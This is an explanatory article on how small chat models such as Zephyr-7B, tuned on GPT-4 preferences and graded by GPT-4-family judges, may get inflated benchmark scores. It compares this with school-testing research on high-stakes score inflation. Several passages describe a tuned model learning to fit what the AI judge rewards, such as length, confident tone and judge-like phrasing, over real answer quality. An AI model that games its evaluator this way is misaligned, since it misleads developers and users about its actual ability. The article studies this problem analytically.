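# Score inflation when small aligned models are judged by automated chat benchmarks

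## How small chat models are tuned on AI feedback and graded by AI judges

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation. Its size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A university group can retrain a small model, which here means one with up to about 14 billion parameters, in a few hours. People used to choose the better of two answers, so that training could push the model towards it, and grade the finished model. Since 2023, researchers have often used a larger language model for both jobs. The larger model's preferences between answers, when used in training, are called AI feedback. When it scores answers to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, it is called an AI judge.

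This is fast and costs little, but it makes a higher score hard to interpret. A tuned model may score higher because its answers improved, because they now suit users better, or because training taught it what the judge rewards. Researchers who study school testing call the worrying case score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the improvement in the ability the scores are taken to measure. The training and grading of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Hugging Face, show how this could happen. The model is outdated, but Hugging Face published the whole recipe.

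### Supervised tuning

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) started from Mistral 7B, an openly available model that could continue a text but had no training as an assistant. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Supervised tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make example answers more probable given their prompts. It raises the average of log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the example answer y after the prompt x.

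The examples came from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model had generated. The team first trained on all of them, but the resulting model made capitalization errors and opened answers by saying it had no personal experiences, even when the question was how to clean a car. So the team corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unhelpful dialogues and kept about 200,000. They trained the released Zephyr on these in a single pass.

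They also tried skipping this stage and training on preferences straight away. That model never properly learned the chat format, and after answering, it kept printing the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next.

### Preferences from GPT-4

The next stage needs pairs of answers labelled by which is better. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had built a large public set of ratings using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, instead of human annotators. They collected 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets. For each instruction, they took one answer from each of four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca-7B, an early small chat model, to GPT-4 itself. Each model also received a randomly drawn principle to follow, such as being truthful, which made the answers differ more.

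Cui and colleagues included models of different sizes from the same family in the pool, so that the same style would appear in both good and poor answers. They worried that if one family always wrote the best answers, its style would correlate with quality throughout the data, and a model trained on the data might learn the style instead of the quality.

GPT-4 then read all four answers to an instruction together and scored each from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its prompt described what each score meant and required a written rationale. This produced ratings for about 256,000 answers, some of them GPT-4's own. If every model in the pool was equally likely to be chosen, GPT-4 answered about 4 in every 17 instructions, or some 15,000 in all, and then rated its own answer alongside three others.

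Tunstall and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs by averaging each answer's four aspect scores. They labeled the answer with the highest average as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. The random choice gave a less clear contrast than always rejecting the worst answer, but the team wanted variety and a harder task.

### The DPO loss

Preference tuning makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The older way of doing it has two steps. First the developer trains a separate reward model, which gives each answer a number r(x, y), on the assumption that the chance of an annotator preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

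$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chat model to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model. The penalized problem has a known best solution, the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

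$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where π_r is the best solution, π_ref the starting model and Z(x) the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that contains only probabilities from the chat model and its starting copy:

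$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is the loss for a single pair, and training lowers its average over all the pairs. In each pair, x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). π_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model after supervised tuning. Δ(y) is the change in the log-probability of answer y since preference tuning began. β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference model, and Zephyr's makers used 0.1. All logarithms are natural.

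Suppose GPT-4's average scores for four answers to the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" are 4.75, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0. The first answer is the preferred one, and the second is randomly drawn as the rejected one. Suppose also that the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer, which is shorter, −95.

At the start of training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both changes are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Some steps later, the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by 4 to −116, and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 6 to −101. The expression inside σ is now 0.1 × (4 − (−6)) = 1.0. Since σ(1.0) = 0.731, the loss has dropped to 0.313.

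| State of training | Change in log-probability, preferred | Change in log-probability, rejected | Value inside σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Later | +4 | −6 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Both answers less likely | −2 | −12 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Wrong order | −2 | +3 | −0.5 | 0.974 |

As the third row shows, the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each pair's gradient is weighted by σ of the rejected answer's implied reward minus the preferred answer's. That weight is 0.62 for the pair in the fourth row, which is in the wrong order, and 0.27 for the pairs with a gap of 1.0, so training gives the most weight to pairs the model still ranks incorrectly.

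This calculation uses only the order of GPT-4's scores, so the loss is the same whether GPT-4 rated the two answers 4.75 and 4.0 or 4.75 and 2.0. The formula has no term for quality, and the implied reward is whatever function of prompts and answers best reproduces the labels, which for Zephyr came from GPT-4.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard procedure as sampling answers from the reference model and having people label them, but add that in practice one would like to reuse existing datasets. Tunstall and colleagues did this with Zephyr, which they trained on judgments of other models' answers, without any human labelling. Zephyr generated no answers of its own during training. The released version was trained on the preference pairs in three passes, and each training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

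### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Work on small chat models often uses three benchmarks with AI judges. They substitute for human votes like those collected by Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put the same prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Such votes are expensive, and gathering them takes too long for a developer who wants to compare ten versions of a model in an afternoon. The table gives each benchmark's default settings.

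| Benchmark | Prompts | Default judge | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80, two turns each | GPT-4 | none | average grade, 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval, version 1 (2023) | 805 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | win rate |
| AlpacaEval, version 2 (2024) | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate, weighted by the judge's probabilities |
| Arena-Hard, v0.1 (2024) | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | win rate |
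| Arena-Hard, v2.0 (2025) | 750 | GPT-4.1, or Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | win rate, adjusted for style |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions written by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a fixed follow-up, so some papers count 160 questions. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, a model that answers the first part correctly already has an answer to the second. In the usual mode,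 the judge sees a single model's answers and grades each turn from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average. Zheng and colleagues also describe a mode in which the judge compares two models' answers directly, and they warn that single grades may miss small differences between models and may shift if the judge model changes.

*AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 805 single-turn instructions. For each one, the judge is given the tested model's answer and a baseline model's answer in random order. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge prefers the tested model, so a model level with the baseline scores 50 percent. The documentation prints one comparison in full, made with a variant of the judge that explains its choices. On a question about how the US states got their names, the judge prefers GPT-4 Turbo's answer to GPT-4's. It explains that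 GPT-4 Turbo's answer has more detail, more examples and bold headings, while GPT-4's is accurate but less comprehensive.

Version 2 of AlpacaEval, released in January 2024, replaced both the baseline (text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model) and the judge (GPT-4) with GPT-4 Turbo, so each tested model's answer is now compared with one that the judge model wrote. The judge now names the better answer with a single token, and the score uses the probability assigned to that token instead of the choice alone. If the judge gives the tested model probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on three prompts, version 1 would have counted two wins out of three, or 67 percent, while version 2 averages the probabilities to get 60 percent. Since March 2024 the headline score has also been corrected for answer length, using the method introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues,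 2024). The two versions' scores are on quite different scales. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3 percent in version 1 and, before the length correction, 23.6 percent in version 2.

Software also chose the prompts for Arena-Hard. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, including specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five, then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. The resulting 500 prompts lean heavily towards technical problem-solving.

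The judge writes its own solution to the prompt, then rates the two answers on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. A heavy defeat therefore lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge does this twice, with the positions swapped, to cancel any tendency to favour the answer shown first, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies DPO, turns the verdicts into a win rate. The paper treats the judge and baseline as replaceable; the table lists the defaults from the *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset card.

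Arena-Hard v2 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and each part has its own baseline. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4.1 as the default judge in the benchmark's configuration but Gemini 2.5 as the judge for the official leaderboard, so two papers can both report "Arena-Hard v2" results after using judges from different companies.

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench remain in use in 2026, at least in research on preference tuning. *S-SPPO* (2026) uses all three to test a new tuning method on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses all three, and its largest model is Mistral-7B. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard v2. Lushtaku and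 colleagues run the same benchmarks on newer small models such as Qwen3.5-9B and Olmo-3-7B, but they use an open judge, Gemma-4-31B, partly because old measurements can't be repeated once companies alter or retire closed judges. Large developers may rely on other evidence. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google gives human votes from Arena for two of its larger models and scores on conventional fixed benchmarks for the whole range, including the small models.

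### GPT-4 as both teacher and examiner

Tunstall and colleagues graded Zephyr on MT-Bench and the first version of AlpacaEval. GPT-4 was the judge on both and had also supplied every preference in the training data. It also influenced the choice of settings, because the team compared different numbers of training passes by their MT-Bench scores and released the model trained with the highest-scoring combination.

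The paper lists the use of GPT-4 as evaluator as its main limitation, because GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. It also reports results from four multiple-choice tests with no AI judge, used to check that tuning had not damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning, but acknowledges that such tests do not directly measure how good a model is in conversation.

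The overlap does not prove that the scores are inflated. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four answers together on four written criteria, while for MT-Bench it gives one answer a single grade, on different prompts. And if GPT-4's preferences mostly follow the quality of an answer, training on them should improve answers, and grading with them should register the improvement. Inflation would come from whatever else GPT-4 rewards, perhaps length, a confident tone or phrasing close to its own. Training pushes the model towards those features as well as towards better answers, and both then raise its benchmark score. The later default judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, weaken the link but do not remove it, since OpenAI made them as well as GPT-4.

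Training Zephyr on GPT-4's preferences could raise its grades from GPT-4 by improving its answers, by fitting them to GPT-4's preferences, or both. The rise in grades alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

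## What school testing found when gains were checked against a second test

Researchers on school testing have worked since the late 1980s on a problem like the one Zephyr's grades pose. American states and districts had begun to judge schools by their pupils' test scores, and the scores went up, but nobody could tell from the scores alone how much more the pupils knew. The researchers therefore gave pupils an audit test, which is a second test of the same subject that nobody had prepared them for. The original is a high-stakes test, whose results bring rewards or penalties to the people who prepare the test-takers. A benchmark that a developer uses to promote a model is the counterpart of the high-stakes test.

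### Why learning should show on both tests

The questions on a third-grade mathematics test, perhaps 40 of them, are a sample from which parents and officials judge how well a child can do that year's mathematics. A second test is another sample of the same subject. A pupil who has learned to subtract across a zero should get 403 − 158 right whether it appears in columns or in a word problem about marbles. So if a district's average rises because its pupils know more mathematics, it should rise on the second test too. If it rises only on the first, the pupils have gained something that helps them on that test and not elsewhere.

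Comparing gains on two tests works only if the tests cover roughly the same material and similar pupils take both. The gains also need a common unit, because ten points may be a lot on one test and very little on another. Researchers usually divide each gain by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve and the average rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the average pupil now does as well as a pupil at about the 62nd percentile did before.

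### A district takes its old test again

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that they promised not to name. The district bought ready-made multiple-choice tests and published each school's median score. After 1986 it replaced one test, which the paper calls Test C, with another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in randomly chosen classes across 36 schools.

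The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average for the seventh month of third grade, when the district tested, and each tenth is one academic month. In 1986, the last year of Test C, the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics. A year later, on the unfamiliar Test B, it scored 3.7. By 1990 its Test B score had risen to 4.3, which would have looked like a full recovery in the district's reports. On Test C, however, the median school scored 3.83 in 1990, about four months below the 1986 result.

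Even that understates the gap between the two tests in 1990. A grade equivalent compares pupils with a national sample, and Test C's sample was seven years older than Test B's. After the researchers converted the Test C scores to newer and harder norms, the median school scored 3.7, six months below its Test B score. By this measure, scores on the live test overstated mathematics achievement by more than half a school year. The median school had also scored 3.7 on Test B in 1987, before three years of rising scores.

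Koretz and colleagues ran three further comparisons in which the same pupils took both tests. The table gives all four results for mathematics.

| Second test | Pupils | How it differed from the live Test B | Score compared with Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C, comparing school medians | 840 | another commercial test in a similar format | 6 months lower |
| Test C, comparing pupils with themselves | about 750 | the same | 7 months and 16 percentile points lower |
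| Alternate test, written by the researchers | 707 | same content, different question formats | 7 months and 15 percentile points lower |
| Parallel form of Test B | 136 | same design, different questions | 1 month lower, same percentile |

The reading results were less clear. The median school lost eight months when the district switched to Test B and had regained only one by 1990. Its reading scores on Test B and Test C that year were almost the same, although the alternate test came out three months lower. In mathematics, scores on Test B had risen and the rise did not appear on Test C. Reading scores had hardly risen on Test B, so there was little gain to inflate.

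Richard Phelps, a long-standing critic of this research, asks in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* (2010) why two tests by different authors should agree. One publisher's third-grade mathematics test may include fractions where another's does not, and the district may have taught different topics in 1990 than in 1986. This objection is fair for the comparisons with Test C but much weaker for the alternate test, which the researchers wrote to match Test B in content. The alternate test had open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer, which the researchers expected to be harder for any pupil. They therefore put the two tests on one scale using pupils from two other districts, one with low stakes and one with high stakes that didn't use Test B. After that correction, pupils in the first district still scored seven months lower on the alternate test than on Test B.

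Phelps also objects that pupils try harder on a test that counts. Koretz and colleagues had included the parallel form mainly to check for this. Pupils took it a few weeks after the live test with nothing at stake, so low effort should have lowered their scores. The scores stayed within one academic month of the live scores in all three subjects. However, practice on the live test may have raised scores while low effort lowered them, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two effects.

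Phelps replies that if the stakes had no effect on effort, there probably were no stakes, and the study was pointless. But the pressure in this district fell on the teachers and the principal, who had months to prepare the class. An eight-year-old gets nothing from a school's published median, so there is little reason to expect extra effort from pupils on test day. Phelps is right that the paper calls the testing program only "perceived as high-stakes" and never explains who perceived it that way. If published averages were the only incentive, the finding applies more widely, because publicity alone would be enough to inflate scores.

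His own explanation is lax security. In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that every state using the big commercial tests reported scores above the national average. Schools often gave these tests themselves and reused the same questions for years, and Cannell blamed cheating. A gain from leaked questions is inflation too, since the pupils have learned only the answers, so the dispute is only about what causes inflation. In the 1991 district, results on the parallel form are evidence against leaks as the main cause. Pupils who had memorized the live questions would have done worse on new ones, and they did not. Leaks could still explain this if teachers had seen both forms, but more likely the preparation fitted whatever all versions of Test B had in common, such as its format and its choice of topics.

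Phelps tried to test the two explanations on Cannell's figures for the states. He measured inflation as the distance of a state's scores above the 50th percentile, corrected for how well the state did on a national test. Among the 20 states with enough data, those with high-stakes tests had 6.5 percentage points less inflation, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the same regression, tighter security went with slightly more inflation, but the estimate was indistinguishable from zero, so it does not support the security explanation. Phelps concedes that some states may have described their security for a different test. A larger problem is that, with one exception, the scores came from commercial tests without formal stakes, so they cannot show whether gains on the high-stakes tests in the same states were real.

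### State gains set against the national assessment

Phelps's complaint that the evidence is thin is fair for the 1991 study alone, which covers one grade in one unnamed district and remains a conference paper with "preliminary" in its title. To audit gains across whole states, researchers could use an existing test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). This federal program tests samples of pupils in reading, mathematics and other subjects. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, outsiders run the sessions, and no pupil or school receives a score. Teachers therefore have little reason to prepare a class for NAEP and would not know what to prepare.

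Texas had the most celebrated gains. Pupils there had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and scores affected the evaluation of teachers and principals and in some cases their pay. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP. Fourth-grade reading is the cleanest case, because both sets of figures run from 1994 to 1998. The average score of white pupils rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and by 0.13 on NAEP, so

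$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{gain on the high-stakes test}}{\text{gain on the audit test}} = \frac{0.31}{0.13} \approx 2.4$$

The average white fourth-grader in 1998 scored at about the 62nd percentile of the 1994 group on the state test, but at about the 55th on NAEP. The gains were 0.31 and 0.13 standard deviations, so about 42 percent of the reported gain carried over to NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the state test, up to 0.49, while pupils of color together gained 0.15 on NAEP, a ratio of up to 3.3. Across subjects and groups, gains in Texas were roughly two to six times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

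In *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies* (2017), Phelps makes a stronger version of the objection about effort. He argues that no one should audit a high-stakes test with a low-stakes one, because uninterested pupils make low-stakes scores unreliable, and he cites more than a dozen studies of motivation. Those studies mainly concern the level of a score, but an audit of gains needs only the change. As Klein and colleagues point out, if lack of interest lowered Texas pupils' NAEP scores by 0.2 standard deviations in both 1994 and 1998, the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Falling effort could explain the gap in the worked example only if it hid 0.18 standard deviations of learning in four years. Effort would also have had to fall only in Texas. If it fell nationwide, the whole country was learning much faster than NAEP scores indicated, since national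 reading scores rose by about as much as those in Texas.

Lax security does not easily explain the Texas gains either. The state wrote new questions every year, which is one of the remedies Cannell and Phelps recommend, and the stakes were formal enough to meet Phelps's strict definition. Teachers did give the test to their own pupils, and there were documented cases of cheating, so we can't rule it out. But Klein and colleagues note that each year's test closely resembled the last in terminology, graphics and question types. Practice on released questions could therefore raise scores without anyone breaking a rule.

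In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and penalize schools based on their results on a new state test. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared gains on that test with gains on NAEP in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). In mathematics, scores rose about four times as much on the state test as on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading, the state average rose by three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP showed no gain. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers said they had made broad changes to their teaching as well as preparing pupils for the test. But they attributed their own schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

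Other states show the same pattern, though the size of the gap varies. The economist Brian Jacob compared four states in the 1990s and found that gains on their own tests were about double those on NAEP. In New York, gains on the state test were later about seven times the NAEP gains in grade 8 and about three times in grade 4.

These ratios look more precise than they are. Kentucky's reading gain has no meaningful ratio because the gain on the audit test was zero, and a ratio of seven can come from a small gain on the audit test as easily as from a large gain on the state test. State NAEP samples are also small, typically about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each subject and grade. In *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min estimate that only about half of the variation between states in two-year NAEP trends since 2009 reflects real differences rather than error. A single state's ratio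 can therefore be far off, and it is safer to average the differences between the two tests' gains over many states.

Reardon and colleagues compare state test trends with NAEP trends in fourth- and eighth-grade reading and mathematics from 2009 to 2024. They exclude the pandemic years and every pair of years in which a state changed its test or standards, which leaves about 630 state trends. On average, state test scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. Two earlier averages, one for 26 states in 2003–2005 and the other for Jacob's four states, were both 0.08 over two years. If the gap kept growing by 0.05 every two years, it would reach 0.10 after four years, a little over half the gap for white fourth-graders in Texas. If this gap is inflation, the average state inflates its scores much less than the famous cases would suggest. The researchers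 caution that part of the gap may be real progress on material that a state's curriculum covers and NAEP does not.

In 2010, Phelps wrote that he knew of only three empirical sources for the view that high stakes inflate scores. The comparisons for Texas, Kentucky and Jacob's four states had already been published by then. With these and the newer work, the argument no longer rests on one secretive study. The cause is still unclear, because a comparison of averages cannot separate the effects of narrow teaching from those of cheating or a change in who takes the test.

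A state can raise its average by leaving weak pupils out. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities from NAEP over the period, while the country as a whole excluded fewer, and that more Texas pupils dropped out or repeated a grade. These changes would have added to Texas's NAEP gains, so the true improvement may have been smaller than NAEP showed, and the inflation larger.

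### Gains that did carry over

A second test can also confirm a gain, at least in part. Texas fourth-graders improved in mathematics by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, depending on the group, well above the national improvement. The state test showed even larger gains, particularly for pupils of color, although its figures cover 1994 to 1998, so the two periods overlap only partly. It is reasonable to conclude that Texas fourth-graders did learn more mathematics and that the state test exaggerated their gains.

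Kentucky's scores on its own reading test rose between 1992 and 1994 without a matching gain on NAEP, but its fourth-graders did better on NAEP in 1998 than in 1994. Critics suspected that the NAEP scores had risen only because the state excluded more pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's test, and concluded that the NAEP gain was as large as first reported.

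Phelps collects further evidence that exams with consequences can raise real achievement. John Bishop repeatedly found that pupils in places with a high-stakes graduation exam did better on separate no-stakes tests, even years before graduation. Linda Winfield compared schools with and without minimum-competency tests, which set a basic standard for pupils to pass. In grade 8, white pupils at schools with these tests scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on NAEP reading than white pupils at schools without them, and the difference for black pupils was 0.38. There was no advantage in grade 4.

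These results are consistent with the findings on inflation. Bishop and Winfield asked whether pupils who face an exam know more than pupils who don't. An audit checks whether the gain in knowledge is as large as scores on the high-stakes test imply. Pupils can learn more because of an exam and still learn less than their scores on it imply. Bishop and Winfield's results also come from low-stakes tests. If pupils try hard enough on NAEP for it to show that exams improve learning, it is hard to reject NAEP as a check on how much exams improve it.

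In the pooled estimates by Reardon and colleagues, states with larger gains on their own tests also tend to have larger gains on NAEP, with a correlation between about 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the period and on how much error one assumes in the state scores. A state's own test therefore carries real information about its progress, but with an upward bias. The researchers find that correcting for this bias can sometimes make state scores a better predictor of a state's true NAEP trend than the noisy NAEP result.

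### Inflation was larger in some schools than in others

The 1991 study found that the gap between Test B and Test C varied widely between schools. This matters because inflation changes the ranking of schools only if some scores are inflated more than others. In the median school, mathematics scores were about half a school year lower on Test C than on Test B, but in five of the 36 schools they were at least a year lower, and in the worst more than three years lower. Five schools did slightly better on Test C. Part of the spread may come from the scale of Test B, which stretches out at the top, and medians from a few classes are noisy. Even so, a parent who used the published scores to choose between two of these schools could easily have chosen wrongly.

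In Texas, inflation appears to have been greater where achievement was low. Between 1994 and 1998, the gap in fourth-grade reading between white and black pupils narrowed sharply on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998 the gap was a full standard deviation on NAEP and about half that on the state test. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time preparing for the state test, and they cite a survey in which teachers in low-performing schools reported more of this preparation. Some pupils, more often white, reached the top of the state test's scale and could improve no further, which may instead explain some of the narrowing.

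A smaller study by the same team compared state test scores with scores on tests other than NAEP. In 1997, about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the state test and, a few weeks later, two science tests and a mathematics test with open-ended questions. On the later tests, schools with more poor pupils had lower averages, as they do almost everywhere, with correlations around −0.7. On the state mathematics test, the correlation was 0.13, and schools with very many poor pupils tended to do better than schools with a moderate number.

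The comparison between tests is odder still:

| Correlation between | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics and multiple-choice science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State mathematics and open-ended mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State mathematics and multiple-choice science | 0.48 | −0.07 |

Correlations are normally higher for school averages than for individual pupils, because averaging cancels out individual luck. In this study, the correlations involving the state test disappeared when scores were averaged by school. Pupils who did well on the state test also tended to do well on the others, but a school's average on the state test did not predict its average on anything else. We would expect this pattern if the amount of preparation varied between schools but was similar for pupils within a school. Klein and colleagues decline to generalize because their sample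 of 20 schools from one part of Texas is small and unrepresentative.

In the 1991 district, the change in a school's Test C scores had essentially no relationship with its share of poor or minority pupils, although the researchers had expected more inflation among low-scoring minority pupils. Nearly all the schools in that sample were poor, so there was little contrast to find. But Phelps found a strong correlation of −0.67 between a state's general achievement and the inflation of its commercial test scores, and concluded that officials in low-scoring states inflate results to make up for a bad reputation. That correlation is probably too strong, because he calculated inflation by subtracting each state's NAEP advantage from its commercial test score and then compared the result with NAEP again. An error in a state's NAEP score therefore pushes the two figures in opposite directions.

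### Audit questions inside the live test

NAEP can show that a state's gains are inflated, but not in which schools, because it produces no school scores. It also covers only some grades and years, follows its own curriculum, and does not settle the argument about effort. Koretz and others proposed avoiding these problems by building the audit into the high-stakes test. Their self-monitoring assessment is a live test that includes some audit items, unfamiliar questions on the same material as the rest.

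The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011), a five-year grant project that Koretz led at Harvard, set out steps for detecting score inflation. Researchers first look through past tests for patterns that teachers could predict. They then check whether scores have risen faster on the predictable questions than on the others. Finally, they write audit items that break the patterns, place them in the live test, and compare pupils' results on these items with their results on the predictable questions.

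Suppose pupils taking a state's test have had to find the area of a rectangle every year, always from a drawing with both sides labelled. A teacher can train a class to multiply the two numbers. On an audit item, pupils might instead have to find one side from the area and the other side. Pupils who understand area can answer both questions, but those who have learned only to multiply the numbers in the drawing will miss the second.

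Pupils may score lower on the audit items simply because those items are harder, so the evidence for inflation comes from comparing schools. Suppose pupils at one school answer 80 percent of the familiar questions and 60 percent of the audit items correctly, while pupils at another answer 75 and 67 percent. Both schools had the same questions, so if the audit items are just harder, scores should drop by about the same amount at each. They drop by 20 points at the first school and 8 at the second. The extra 12 points suggest that more of the first school's score depends on the familiar form of the questions.

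This arrangement answers the objection about effort, because pupils take the audit items in the same booklet on the same morning, with the same consequences, and cannot tell which they are. It also answers part of the objection about security. A teacher who saw the booklet in advance or corrected answer sheets afterwards would raise scores on both kinds of question, so such cheating cannot produce the gap between them. For the same reason, the audit items would not detect it. Self-monitoring can reveal inflation that comes from predictable questions, but a testing program still needs sealed booklets and outside supervisors to guard against cheating.

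New York tried the method in its 2011 state mathematics tests, in three grades with nearly 200,000 pupils each. The audit items worked as expected in two of the grades. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues published the results in 2016 as *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*.

The design was biased against finding inflation, which makes the two positive results more persuasive and the third hard to interpret. Comparisons within one state miss any inflation that all its schools share. If the second school in the example had also drilled its pupils on labelled rectangles, the 12 points would understate the problem at the first. Audit items must also stay within the state's curriculum, so some of the preparation for the old questions will help with the new ones. A null result could therefore mean that there was no inflation, or that the audit items were too similar to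 the questions they were supposed to check.

New York's trial was not widely copied. Koretz said in 2020 that the few serious attempts to redesign tests to limit score inflation had led to little further research and had not changed practice (quoted in the Nonpartisan Education Review).

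## What makes a gain inflated, in a classroom and under an AI judge

A second test can show that a gain is inflated, but not how the inflation arose. Inflation is possible because a test samples only part of its subject. Koretz (2011), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a vocabulary test of 40 words. The tester picks words that some applicants know and others do not, since words that everyone or almost no one knows would not distinguish between applicants. Someone who knows 30 of the 40 words probably also knows more of the thousands left out than someone who knows 15. But if the list leaks a week early and applicants learn just those 40, their scores no longer indicate who knows more of the other words.

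### Test weights and inference weights

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, turned this idea into a general account of real and inflated gains, which Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, restate with a short piece of mathematics. They treat a test as a collection of performance elements, a deliberately vague term for anything in a test-taker's performance that affects the score or the conclusion people draw from it. Skill at long division is one element, and familiarity with multiple-choice questions is another. The score S can be any function of performance p on the n elements:

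$$S = f(p_1, \ldots, p_n), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial p_i}$$

The test weight λᵢ is how much the score changes when performance on element i improves slightly and everything else stays the same.

People use the score to draw a conclusion, such as "these pupils have learned more mathematics". The target of inference is what that conclusion is about, and each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to that target. A test always omits some elements that matter for the conclusion, and most of them if the subject is broad. Other elements, such as the style of the questions, affect the score but have an inference weight of zero.

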